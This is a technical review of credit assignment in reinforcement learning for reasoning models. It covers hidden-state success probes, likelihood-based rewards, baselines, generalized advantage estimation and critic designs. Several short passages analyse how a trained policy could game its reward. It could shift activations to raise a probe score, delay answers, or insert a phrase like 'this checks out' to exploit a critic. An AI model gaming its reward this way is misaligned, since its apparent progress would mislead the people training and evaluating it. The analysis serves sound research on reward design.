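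Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on QwQ-32B. Such models often reach an answer and then continue reasoning, sometimes starting again. Zhang and colleagues split the reasoning into chunks at words like "wait" and "alternatively", and used another model to find and grade the intermediate answer in each chunk. The probe, a linear classifier or a small two-layer network, used the last layer's hidden state at the end of a chunk to predict whether that chunk's answer was correct. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on the harder AIME competition and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points across models and datasets. The gap grew when the test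 problems differed from the training problems. A probe trained on MATH still ranked AIME answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by 28 points on average.

These probes read the hidden state after the policy has written an answer, so their task is closer to checking the answer than to forecasting whether it will be correct. When Zhang and colleagues moved the probe to earlier points in the chunk, accuracy on MATH fell from 79% to 74% just before the end, 69% halfway and 65% a tenth of the way in. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of that model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about as well as the best of them. The training loss also gave the two classes different weights, which can lower raw accuracy.

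### The difficulty of the question

A true forecast has to come earlier in the reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would answer correctly, using its hidden states after the first few tokens of reasoning on 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After four tokens, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline that combined the text's length so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

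Four tokens can hardly contain any reasoning, but the hidden state also carries information about the question. A probe that detects hard questions will often predict failure correctly without learning anything about the attempt. In David's data, the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the question's group would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, and some of that may reflect differences in difficulty within each group. The answers also had a limit of 512 tokens, which 566 of the 1,500 reached. Some answers counted as wrong may have been unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting length.

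This objection is serious for reinforcement learning because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt in the group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. A probe could therefore have an AUROC of 0.84 and still be useless as a reward if it can't tell good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles in which the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin first placed the probe just before the line with the final answer, but found that in 56% of the answers in one set, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by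 then. The later tests used only the first 48 tokens, and only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer.

The probe's AUROC on the first set of questions was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules. This baseline reached 0.681 and the probe reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The activations therefore added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

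The comparison within questions gave a different result. Kirin compared 73 pairs of attempts, each with one right and one wrong attempt at the same question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. So on this task the probe's scores reflected something about the attempt itself.

The probe seems mostly to detect attempts that are about to answer too soon, and may not measure the quality of the reasoning. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt committed to an answer first in 78% of pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. A policy rewarded by such a probe might learn to delay its answers. The information was also largely visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies, given the same 48 tokens, ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The result may not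 generalise. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a sister model, both with intervals that include chance.

### Finding the step that failed

Rewarding single steps requires even more of a probe, because it has to show where in an attempt the success probability changed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 models of four and eight billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They took attempts that ended in a wrong answer and sampled between 4 and 16 rollouts from prefixes of those attempts. In some attempts, the success rate started above 0.1 but at some step fell to 0.1 or below and stayed there. The probe's task was to find that step.

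They compared the probes with a rule that used only the attempt's length to place the failing step at a fixed fraction of the way through. This is a reasonable guess because the median failing step came 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. One probe was trained directly on the location of the failing step and could use the whole finished attempt. On 2,289 failed attempts by the smaller model, it did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule, but only under one of two training set-ups.

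Another probe was trained to predict the rollout success rates, which is what a step reward would need. Its average error per step was larger than the error from always predicting zero. However, the comparison used absolute error, which favours the median over the mean. If most of the measured rates were zero, even a probe that estimated the mean correctly could have a larger error than always predicting zero.

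The probe trained on copied outcomes has a different weakness. It overrated many of the larger model's failed attempts, although it predicted the final result with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier using eleven features of the text. At the end of the failed attempts, the probe still gave a success probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of those with an identifiable failing step and to 47% of those that had remained recoverable throughout. The share was within two percentage points of 81% for attempts whose success rate had never exceeded 0.1, even at the start.

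Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain much of the poor localisation, because a handful of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Also, for about half of the attempts, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. A better probe of the same activations may well do better.

### Comparing candidate tokens

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, asked whether the policy's activations show which of several plausible next tokens is more likely to lead to a correct answer. They picked 500 points at which Qwen3-1.7B was unusually uncertain about the next token. For each candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, they sampled 128 rollouts, almost 350,000 in all. They then subtracted the average success rate of the candidates at that point from each candidate's success rate. The result is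 close to the advantage in the policy gradient, except that the average counts every candidate equally, however probable it is. Because all candidates at a point follow the same prefix, the difficulty of the question cannot explain the differences between them.

The best probe used four numbers from one layer. Among pairs of candidates whose measured success rates differed by at least eight points, it had an AUROC of 0.587, compared with 0.509 for the model's own next-token probabilities. The signal is weak, and 0.587 is probably slightly too high because it is the best result from a search over many layers and probe sizes. However, noise in the labels lowers the score. At a success rate of 50%, an estimate from 128 rollouts has a standard error of 4.4 points, and the average gap between the best and worst candidate was only 7.3 points.

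Even so, such a probe was somewhat useful during generation. Yang and colleagues used a similar probe, based on four numbers from a later layer, to choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per attempt on 100 problems held out from its training. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, and the interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8%, so the probe's own contribution is less certain than the overall gain.

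### The probability of the known answer

The other signal needs no classifier. Let a* be the reference answer and s the question together with the reasoning so far. The policy's probability of writing that answer next is

$$P(a^\star \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{|a^\star|} \pi_\theta\left(a^\star_j \mid s,\, a^\star_1, \dots, a^\star_{j-1}\right)$$

where a*_j is the answer's j-th token. To compute it, one appends the reference answer to the reasoning and runs the policy over it once, without sampling anything.

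When the reasoning is complete, P is the expected value of a 0/1 reward for matching the reference answer exactly. It gives the same training signal on average as that reward, but with less noise, because it uses the exact probability instead of one sampled answer. At an unfinished prefix, P differs from the success probability V because P is the chance of writing the correct answer *immediately*, whereas V allows for the reasoning still to come. After step 1 of the fraction problem, V was 0.60, but a policy forced to answer on the spot might write 14 only 5% of the time. P also depends on the wording of the answer, so a policy that prefers "0.4" gets little credit if the reference answer is "2/5".

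Either P or its logarithm can serve as the reward. For a complete chain of thought z, and with P short for P(a* | question, z), the gradients of the average reward are

$$\nabla J_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[P\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z) + \nabla\log P\right)\right]$$

$$\nabla J_{\text{log}} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log P\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z) + \nabla\log P\right]$$

In both, the term with ∇log π_θ(z) reinforces chains of thought that make the answer likely, and the term with ∇log P trains the policy to give the answer after the chain it has written. With the plain probability, both terms are multiplied by P, so if P is a millionth, the policy learns almost nothing. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because two chains with P = 0.00001 and P = 0.000001 differ by less than 0.00001. Their logarithms differ by 2.3, as much as those of 0.5 and 0.05. Long answers run into this problem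 because P shrinks with each token. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, P is about 10⁻³⁰. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could enlarge the differences, but the experiments below subtracted only a mean.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two models with three billion parameters each. The table shows accuracy on MATH and DeepScaleR, two sets of mathematics problems with short answers. When the model writes its answer, "greedy" means it always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws each token at random according to its own probabilities.

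| Model and dataset | Answer | 0/1 reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | greedy | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| | sampled | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | greedy | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| | sampled | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | greedy | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| | sampled | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | greedy | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| | sampled | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |

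With greedy answers, the three rewards perform almost equally, except in one of the four cases, where both likelihood rewards score three to four points higher. With sampled answers, the log-probability reward scores 7 to 13 points lower than the 0/1 reward, probably because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.01 to almost zero barely changes P but greatly lowers log P, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

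On long answers that a program cannot check, such as written proofs, the results matched the arithmetic above. The probability reward barely changed the Llama model. The log-probability reward made the reference proofs more likely, but no more than ordinary training on the proofs without any reasoning did, and the average chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter chains tended to go with a higher log-probability of the answer, which would explain why training initially shortened them. On the mathematics problems the chains also shortened at first but then recovered. Penalising short chains kept them long but worsened performance.

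### Measuring the probability after every step

These rewards assign one number to the whole chain of thought. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, measure instead how much each token changes the log-probability of the answer:

$$v_i = \log P(a^\star \mid s_i) - \log P(a^\star \mid s_{i-1})$$

Here s_i is the prefix up to token i. They call the method CoT-Flow, because they picture reasoning as a flow of probability towards the answer, with v_i as its speed. The same formula works for whole steps. With invented probabilities, the failed attempt at the fraction problem might look like this:

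| Point in the attempt | Chance of writing 14 at once | Change | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.010 | | |
| After step 1 (correct equation) | 0.050 | +0.040 | +1.61 |
| After step 2 (the 7 not doubled) | 0.005 | −0.045 | −2.30 |
| After step 3 (wrong answer) | 0.001 | −0.004 | −1.61 |

Both versions reward step 1 and penalize step 2. But the logarithmic version also penalizes step 3 as much as it rewards step 1, even though the slip had already made a wrong answer nearly certain before step 3. This is because a drop from 0.005 to 0.001 counts as much on a logarithmic scale as a drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

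Adding up the gains also cancels every intermediate log P(a* | s_i), leaving the last value minus the first. The first depends only on the question, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. CoT-Flow's main training term uses this sum as the reward for the attempt and gives every token the same group-relative advantage. That term is therefore equivalent to the log-probability reward on the whole chain, and the individual v_i have no effect on it. A second term makes tokens in above-average attempts more likely and gives later tokens more weight, but this weight depends on a token's position and not on its v_i.

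A policy could increase v_i by making the answer less likely beforehand, so Liu and colleagues block the gradient from passing through the earlier log-probability. They trained Qwen3 models on 5,000 mathematics problems. In their plots, these models achieve better combinations of accuracy and length than models trained with GRPO or the plain probability reward. The largest gain they report as a number, from 40.8% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 with a four-billion-parameter model, comes from a decoding rule that involves no training. The rule prefers tokens that become more likely when the prompt tells the model that it has been given the answer, although the space for the answer is empty.

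Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, short for Probabilistic Process Supervision, avoid asking for the answer too early. They show the policy the question with its reference answer and have it write several chains of thought. The chain that makes the reference answer most likely becomes the model solution. They then cut each ordinary attempt into segments of equal length. After each segment except the last, they ask how likely the policy is to continue with a remaining part of the model solution:

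$$r_i = \max_t\left[\log\pi_\theta(g_t \mid q, z_{1:i}) - \log\pi_\theta(g_t \mid q, \text{masked } z_{1:i})\right]$$

where q is the question, z_{1:i} is the attempt up to segment i, and g_t is the model solution from point t onwards. The subtracted term uses a masked version of the attempt, so that a continuation that is likely anyway earns nothing. Taking the maximum over t lets the attempt be further along or further behind than the model solution. Only the last segment gets the log-probability of the reference answer itself. A prefix can therefore score well long before the policy is able to state the answer, but a correct route that differs from the model solution may score badly.

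The method again combines the segment scores into a single number per attempt, this time using a weighted average that favours later segments. It uses this number only when every properly formatted attempt in the group has failed. A 0/1 reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so any useful ranking of the failures helps. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% across three automatic judges with the segment scores and 68.4% without them. On medical questions, the figures were 24.3% and 22.4%.

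When Zhong and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a plain average, accuracy on DROP fell to 68.0%, slightly below the version with no segment scores. This weakens the evidence that the scores themselves are responsible for the gain. Either the scores help only when early segments count for less, or differences of two points are partly noise.

### Using a probe as the reward

Researchers have trained policies with all the likelihood rewards above, including both stepwise versions, but have used the probes for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident, which saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy at a threshold of 0.9. Kirin used a probe to withhold doubtful answers, and Yang and colleagues used one to choose tokens. David only measured what the probes could predict, as did Subhnil and colleagues. *Your Language Model Is Its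 Own Critic* (Choi and colleagues, 2026), which Yang and colleagues cite, uses hidden states in reinforcement learning, but as a critic that estimates value rather than as a reward.

Rewarding a policy with a probe calls for care because the probe's input comes from the network being trained. The probe's w is a direction in the space of hidden states that was associated with success in the policy when the probe was fitted. Each update changes the weights that produce h, so the same text can later get a different score even though w is fixed, whereas a separate reward model with fixed weights would always give it the same score. If the gradient also passes through the probe, the policy can raise its reward by shifting h along w, whether or not its answers improve. Without that gradient, the pressure is less direct, but training still favours whatever raises the score.

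This argument has not been tested directly, since none of the probe experiments above trained a policy against its probe. There is some evidence on parts of it. Kirin pushed the activations along directions taken from probes without improving the answers, which fits the worry that a probe's score can rise when the model is no more likely to succeed. However, ordinary reinforcement learning seems to leave such directions largely in place. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers, trained on the final version of the model, worked on two earlier versions almost as well as probes trained on those versions, though the model had not been trained against the probes.

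Training directly on hidden states does not necessarily damage reasoning either. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added a small loss during reinforcement learning that makes the hidden states of correct attempts more alike just before the answer. A four-billion-parameter model's average over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.2%. However, the loss applied only to attempts whose answers had passed the check, so the policy could not reduce it by making the hidden states of wrong attempts resemble those of correct ones.

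The natural precaution is to keep refitting the probe on the policy's latest attempts, whose outcomes the training run checks anyway. Refitting a linear probe takes little compute and would correct for gradual drift. It would help less if the policy learned to produce the same activations in good and bad attempts, because no choice of w could then separate them.

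## Using the prediction as a baseline for the final reward

The safest way to use a prediction in training is to subtract it from the outcome reward rather than use it as a reward itself. The policy still receives reward only for correct final answers, but the update is larger when success was less expected. A correct answer from a prefix with a success probability of 0.10 changes the policy a lot, while one from a prefix at 0.95 changes it very little. PPO's critic and GRPO's group average are both baselines of this kind.

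### Why a wrong baseline does no harm on average

Suppose the advantage in the policy gradient is R − b(s), where b is any function of the prefix s. Averaged over the tokens a that the policy might choose next, the baseline contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

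The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the baseline drops out of the expected gradient at every prefix. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove this for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the choice. The proof doesn't require b to be accurate, so even a critic that predicts success badly leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

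The proof requires that b not depend on the token it is used to evaluate or on any later token. GRPO's group average slightly violates this requirement because it includes each answer's own reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers per question. With 64 answers, the expected gradient is 1.6% too small but points in the right direction.

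The baseline does affect the noise. If the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to the reward, the variance of the gradient at a prefix grows with the average squared advantage, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)^2\right] = V(1-V) + (b-V)^2$$

This is the same sum as for a predictor trained on copied outcomes, so it is also smallest when the baseline equals the success probability V. For the fraction problem, where V is 0.40 at the start, the sum is 0.40 with no baseline and 0.24 with a perfect one. A baseline of 0.90 raises it to 0.49, which is worse than no baseline.

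The same formula shows how much a critic can improve on a group average. After the slip in step 2, V is 0.10. The squared advantage there is 0.09 with a perfect critic and 0.18 with GRPO's baseline, which is still 0.40. Using the average reward over all questions in the batch as the baseline takes even less compute, but it does badly on questions far from that average. If the batch average is 0.50 and a question's V is 0.05, the squared advantage is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 if the baseline were the question's own V. For researchers without enough compute for a critic or large groups, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Advantage Estimation*, suggest estimating a question's V partly from its rewards in earlier training iterations. In a demonstration with a single training question, this performed about as well as using the true V.

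### Generalized advantage estimation

Even a perfect baseline leaves the term V(1 − V), because every token still has to wait for the final outcome, and mistakes that the policy makes thousands of tokens later affect it. The alternative is to judge a token by the critic's next prediction. Write δ_t for the change in prediction at token t, which is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). At the last token there is no next prediction, so δ is R minus the critic's last prediction. Schulman and colleagues combine these changes into one estimate, *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE):

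$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The original formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves this out. With λ = 0, only the immediate change in prediction counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the result is R − V(s_t), the outcome minus a baseline. For values in between, changes count for less the later they come.

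Treating each step of the failed fraction attempt as one action, and taking the critic's predictions to be exact (0.40, 0.60 and 0.10), the advantages are:

| Method | Step 1 (correct equation) | Step 2 (the 7 not doubled) | Step 3 (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| GAE, λ = 1 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| GAE, λ = 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| GAE, λ = 0 | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

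With λ = 1, step 2 gets the largest penalty, but step 1 also gets a large one even though it helped. With λ = 0, step 1 gets credit and step 2 gets most of the penalty. If the critic is right, the two settings give step 1 the same average credit over many attempts, so the only advantage of λ = 0 is faster learning.

In real training, λ applies to each token rather than each step, so even a common setting such as 0.95 quickly reduces the weight of later changes in the prediction. A change 30 tokens later counts for 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If the three changes in the fraction attempt come 30 tokens apart, step 1 gets 0.20 − 0.21 × 0.50 − 0.05 × 0.10, or about +0.09. On a chain of thought with thousands of tokens, λ = 0.95 therefore has nearly the same effect as λ = 0, and the critic rather than the final answer determines the advantage of nearly every token. Schulman and colleagues found that values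 between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best for a simulated walking robot and that λ = 0 was too biased to work well. Their robots chose at most 2,000 actions in an episode and received some reward for each one.

### The price of a λ below 1

Let e(s) be the critic's error at prefix s, meaning its prediction minus the true success probability. Substituting this into the GAE formula shows that the errors change the advantage by

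$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 1}\lambda^{l-1}\,e(s_{t+l})$$

By the proof above, the term −e(s_t) does not bias the policy gradient, because it is fixed before the policy chooses the token. The sum is a weighted average of errors at later prefixes, which do depend on the token. The sum is zero at λ = 1 and equals the error at the next prefix at λ = 0.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.70 after the slip in step 2, instead of 0.10. With λ = 0, step 2 gets an advantage of +0.10, so training makes the slip more likely. Step 3, which correctly carries out the wrong plan, gets −0.70. With λ = 1, step 2 still gets −0.60, and the critic's error only adds noise at step 3. Collecting more attempts does not help at λ = 0, because the critic makes the same error in each one until further training corrects it.

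When λ is below 1, a policy can exploit a critic even though it never receives the critic's predictions as reward. Suppose a phrase such as "this checks out" raises the critic's prediction by 0.80 for 20 tokens, and the prediction then falls back. With λ = 0.95, the phrase gets an undeserved advantage of 0.80 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about +0.51, so the policy learns to write it. The tokens where the prediction falls back get the matching penalty, but this does little to discourage the phrase. The exploit probably does less damage than it would with a fixed reward model, because the critic keeps training on real outcomes and can learn that the phrase doesn't predict a correct answer.

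The order of the updates matters for a similar reason. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before they update the critic on the same attempts. If the critic had memorised those attempts, its predictions could match the outcomes from the first token on, every δ would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. *T1* (2026) describes a recent system for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The system updates the critic first but trains the policy using the predictions from before that update.

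### Why critics fell out of use

Early language-model training with PPO borrowed λ = 0.95 from work on simulated robots and games, and initialized the critic as a copy of a reward model. Both choices caused trouble once chains of thought became long. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained with GRPO and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, simple rules that scored accuracy and format, so it used neither a critic nor a PRM. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned critics because critics take up memory, complicate the code and predict unreliably.

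Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed for the critic of a seven-billion-parameter policy at 112 gigabytes, including the data its optimiser stores. It is also unclear how much the critic helps. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that the critic's predictions shrink towards the average reward of the group, which GRPO computes without a second network. The critic did slightly better than the group average only on questions it had already trained on.

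### Repairing the critic: VC-PPO and VAPO

At the Chinese company ByteDance, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined the failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. Accuracy fell from the start of training, and the answers became much shorter. The program that checked the answers did not score short ones higher, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages and found that they were too high for tokens near the beginning.

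They traced this to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score simply because it is unfinished. The critic therefore predicts higher values as the text goes on, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and GAE treats each rise as progress. Their remedy, *value pretraining*, is to freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the real outcomes before the policy's first update. Their account doesn't fully explain how a bias towards early tokens shortens the answers, but the answers stopped collapsing after value pretraining, which supports the diagnosis.

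The other problem was in the critic's training targets. PPO implementations often compute these with GAE too, so at λ = 0.95 the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the target of a token 100 tokens earlier. At 1,000 tokens the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Early in a long answer, the critic is therefore trained mostly on its own later predictions. Yuan and colleagues use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and keep a lower λ for the policy's advantages, which they call *decoupled GAE*. The combined method is called VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO).

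With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 5.6% for ordinary PPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On graduate-level science questions and programming problems, VC-PPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other.

Varying the policy's λ, with the critic's fixed at 1, gave the most useful result for choosing between bias and noise:

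| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The one setting that keeps the critic's errors out of the gradient did worst. With a well-trained critic, accepting some bias improved results by about 12 points. Schulman and colleagues found that λ below 1 biases the gradient whenever the critic is inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues contradict this, arguing that any critic can be used with any λ without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline V(s_t) and leaves the later predictions in place.

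The test of decoupling itself is hard to interpret. The run labelled as having no decoupling has the same AIME and science scores as the run with λ = 1 for both networks, and may be the same run. If so, the test shows the benefit of a lower λ for the policy but not the effect of the reward's decay in the critic's targets.

Better evidence came a month later in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers. VAPO keeps both repairs and adds five other changes. The one that concerns the critic is a λ that depends on the length l of the answer:

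$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With the paper's α of 0.05, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. A token's advantage then depends mainly on the next 5% of the answer, however long the answer is. It still relies heavily on the critic, because the actual outcome has a weight of only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, for the first token of a long answer.

They trained the same Qwen base model and removed the changes one at a time:

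| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Removing any of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The comparison with DAPO doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because VAPO also imitates its own correct answers, which added about six points. Still, the fixes to the critic made the largest difference within VAPO, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. In spring 2025 this was the strongest evidence that the trouble with critics on long reasoning came from bad critics rather than from the idea of using one.

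### Replacing the critic with rollouts

In October 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO, which drops the critic and instead estimates the value at the end of every reasoning step from K = 9 rollouts of the current policy. The change in estimated value from one step to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the step, as in the λ = 0 row above. The policy doesn't train on these rollouts.

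Unlike a critic's errors at λ = 0, VinePPO's errors do not bias the gradient. Each estimate is correct on average, whichever token came before, so the errors cancel over many attempts, even with K = 1. The individual estimates are still noisy. With nine rollouts per prefix, the standard error in the fraction attempt would be 0.23 for step 1's advantage of +0.20 and 0.19 for step 2's advantage of −0.50. These estimates are far from precise for a single attempt, but the outcome reward alone has a standard deviation of 0.49.

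They tested the method on school and competition mathematics with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They kept the settings they had tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates, so the comparison isolates the quality of those estimates. The extra sampling made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds of the time with the large one, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer updates, respectively. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time.

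The result also shows that explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, is a poor guide to how well the critic compares actions. PPO's critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, but for most of training it was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

VinePPO's weakness is the amount of compute it needs for long reasoning. With K rollouts per step, an attempt with M steps needs about K × M/2 times as many extra tokens as the attempt itself contains, because the average rollout covers half of the attempt. With nine rollouts per step, that is 45 times for a 10-step solution and 450 times for a 100-step chain of thought. The measured slowdowns were smaller than these ratios because fast parallel generation offsets some of the extra work, but the tests used short solutions. Yuan and colleagues and the VAPO team, who worked with answers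 of many thousands of tokens, fixed the learned critic instead.

### Critics in 2026

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted published training methods by design choice in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. They found that most methods still use policy gradients without a critic, and that nearly all assign credit from complete outcomes rather than intermediate predictions. The survey can't show what the largest laboratories do in private.

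The VC-PPO and VAPO comparisons each used one batch size, which turns out to matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of attempts per update. A larger batch averages out noise but leaves bias untouched, so it should favour GRPO. They describe how well a method's gradient points in the right direction by

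$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where B is the batch size, ĝ_B is the estimated gradient and g the true one. The constant c is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data, and ν measures its noise. Take, for illustration, a critic-based method with c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a critic-free one with c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At 100 attempts per update, the cosines are 0.57 and 0.30, so the critic is well ahead. At 10,000 they are 0.80 and 0.95. The lines cross at 1,500.

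The experiments followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a three-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed PPO from 1,024 attempts per update when PPO relied heavily on its critic (α = 0.1 in the VAPO formula). When PPO relied on it lightly (α = 1.5), PPO did better at small batches and the two performed equally from 256 attempts. For agents working in a terminal, with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, GRPO needed 2,048 attempts to match PPO, though there was only one training run per setting. On a simulated running robot with 200 actions per episode, PPO with light or moderate reliance on the critic still did better at 65,536 attempts per update. Once GRPO matched PPO, it needed less compute for the same performance.

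With an α of 0.05, VAPO relies on the critic more heavily than any of these, but its 512 attempts per update fall in the range where Wei and colleagues would expect a critic to help. In their own mathematics runs, they pretrained the critic and showed it the reference answer and a solution, advantages that many critics lack. This should make the critic's predictions much better, and it does not bias the baseline, because the reference answer is fixed before the policy writes anything.

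Critics may come back into use for long agent tasks, because each attempt takes a lot of compute and large batches are harder to run. The T1 system trains its terminal agent with PPO and a critic as large as the policy. It uses λ = 1, which gives up finer credit assignment but keeps the critic's errors from biasing the policy gradient. It also trains the critic for a full pass over the tasks before the policy's first update.

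*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) keeps the learned baseline but avoids the second large network. Its method, POISE, fits a small readout to the policy's hidden states, samples two attempts per question, and computes each attempt's baseline from the other attempt. The baseline therefore cannot depend on the tokens of the attempt it is applied to, as the proof requires. With two different policies, POISE had a higher average score than PPO with a full critic and λ = 1, although PPO scored higher in some subject areas.

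## Why critics predict poorly, and designs that predict better

The standard critic is a copy of the language model in which a single linear layer replaces the part that produces word probabilities. At every token, this layer turns the last hidden state into a predicted probability of success, and training moves that prediction towards the attempt's final reward of 0 or 1. In 2026, several groups tested critics by sampling many rollouts from the same prefixes and comparing the measured success rates with the critics' predictions. The critics predicted poorly, even though a critic receives everything the policy has written and is usually as large as the policy. The groups disagree about why.

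### What the standard critic misses

*Hista and Numca* reports an average error of 0.161 for the critic on about 5,000 prefixes from mathematics problems it had not trained on. Predicting the group's average reward at every prefix, which ignores the reasoning, gives an error of 0.164. Noise in the measured success rates accounts for some of the error and affects both figures alike. Each rate comes from 20 rollouts and would be off by about 0.09 on average at a success probability of 0.5.

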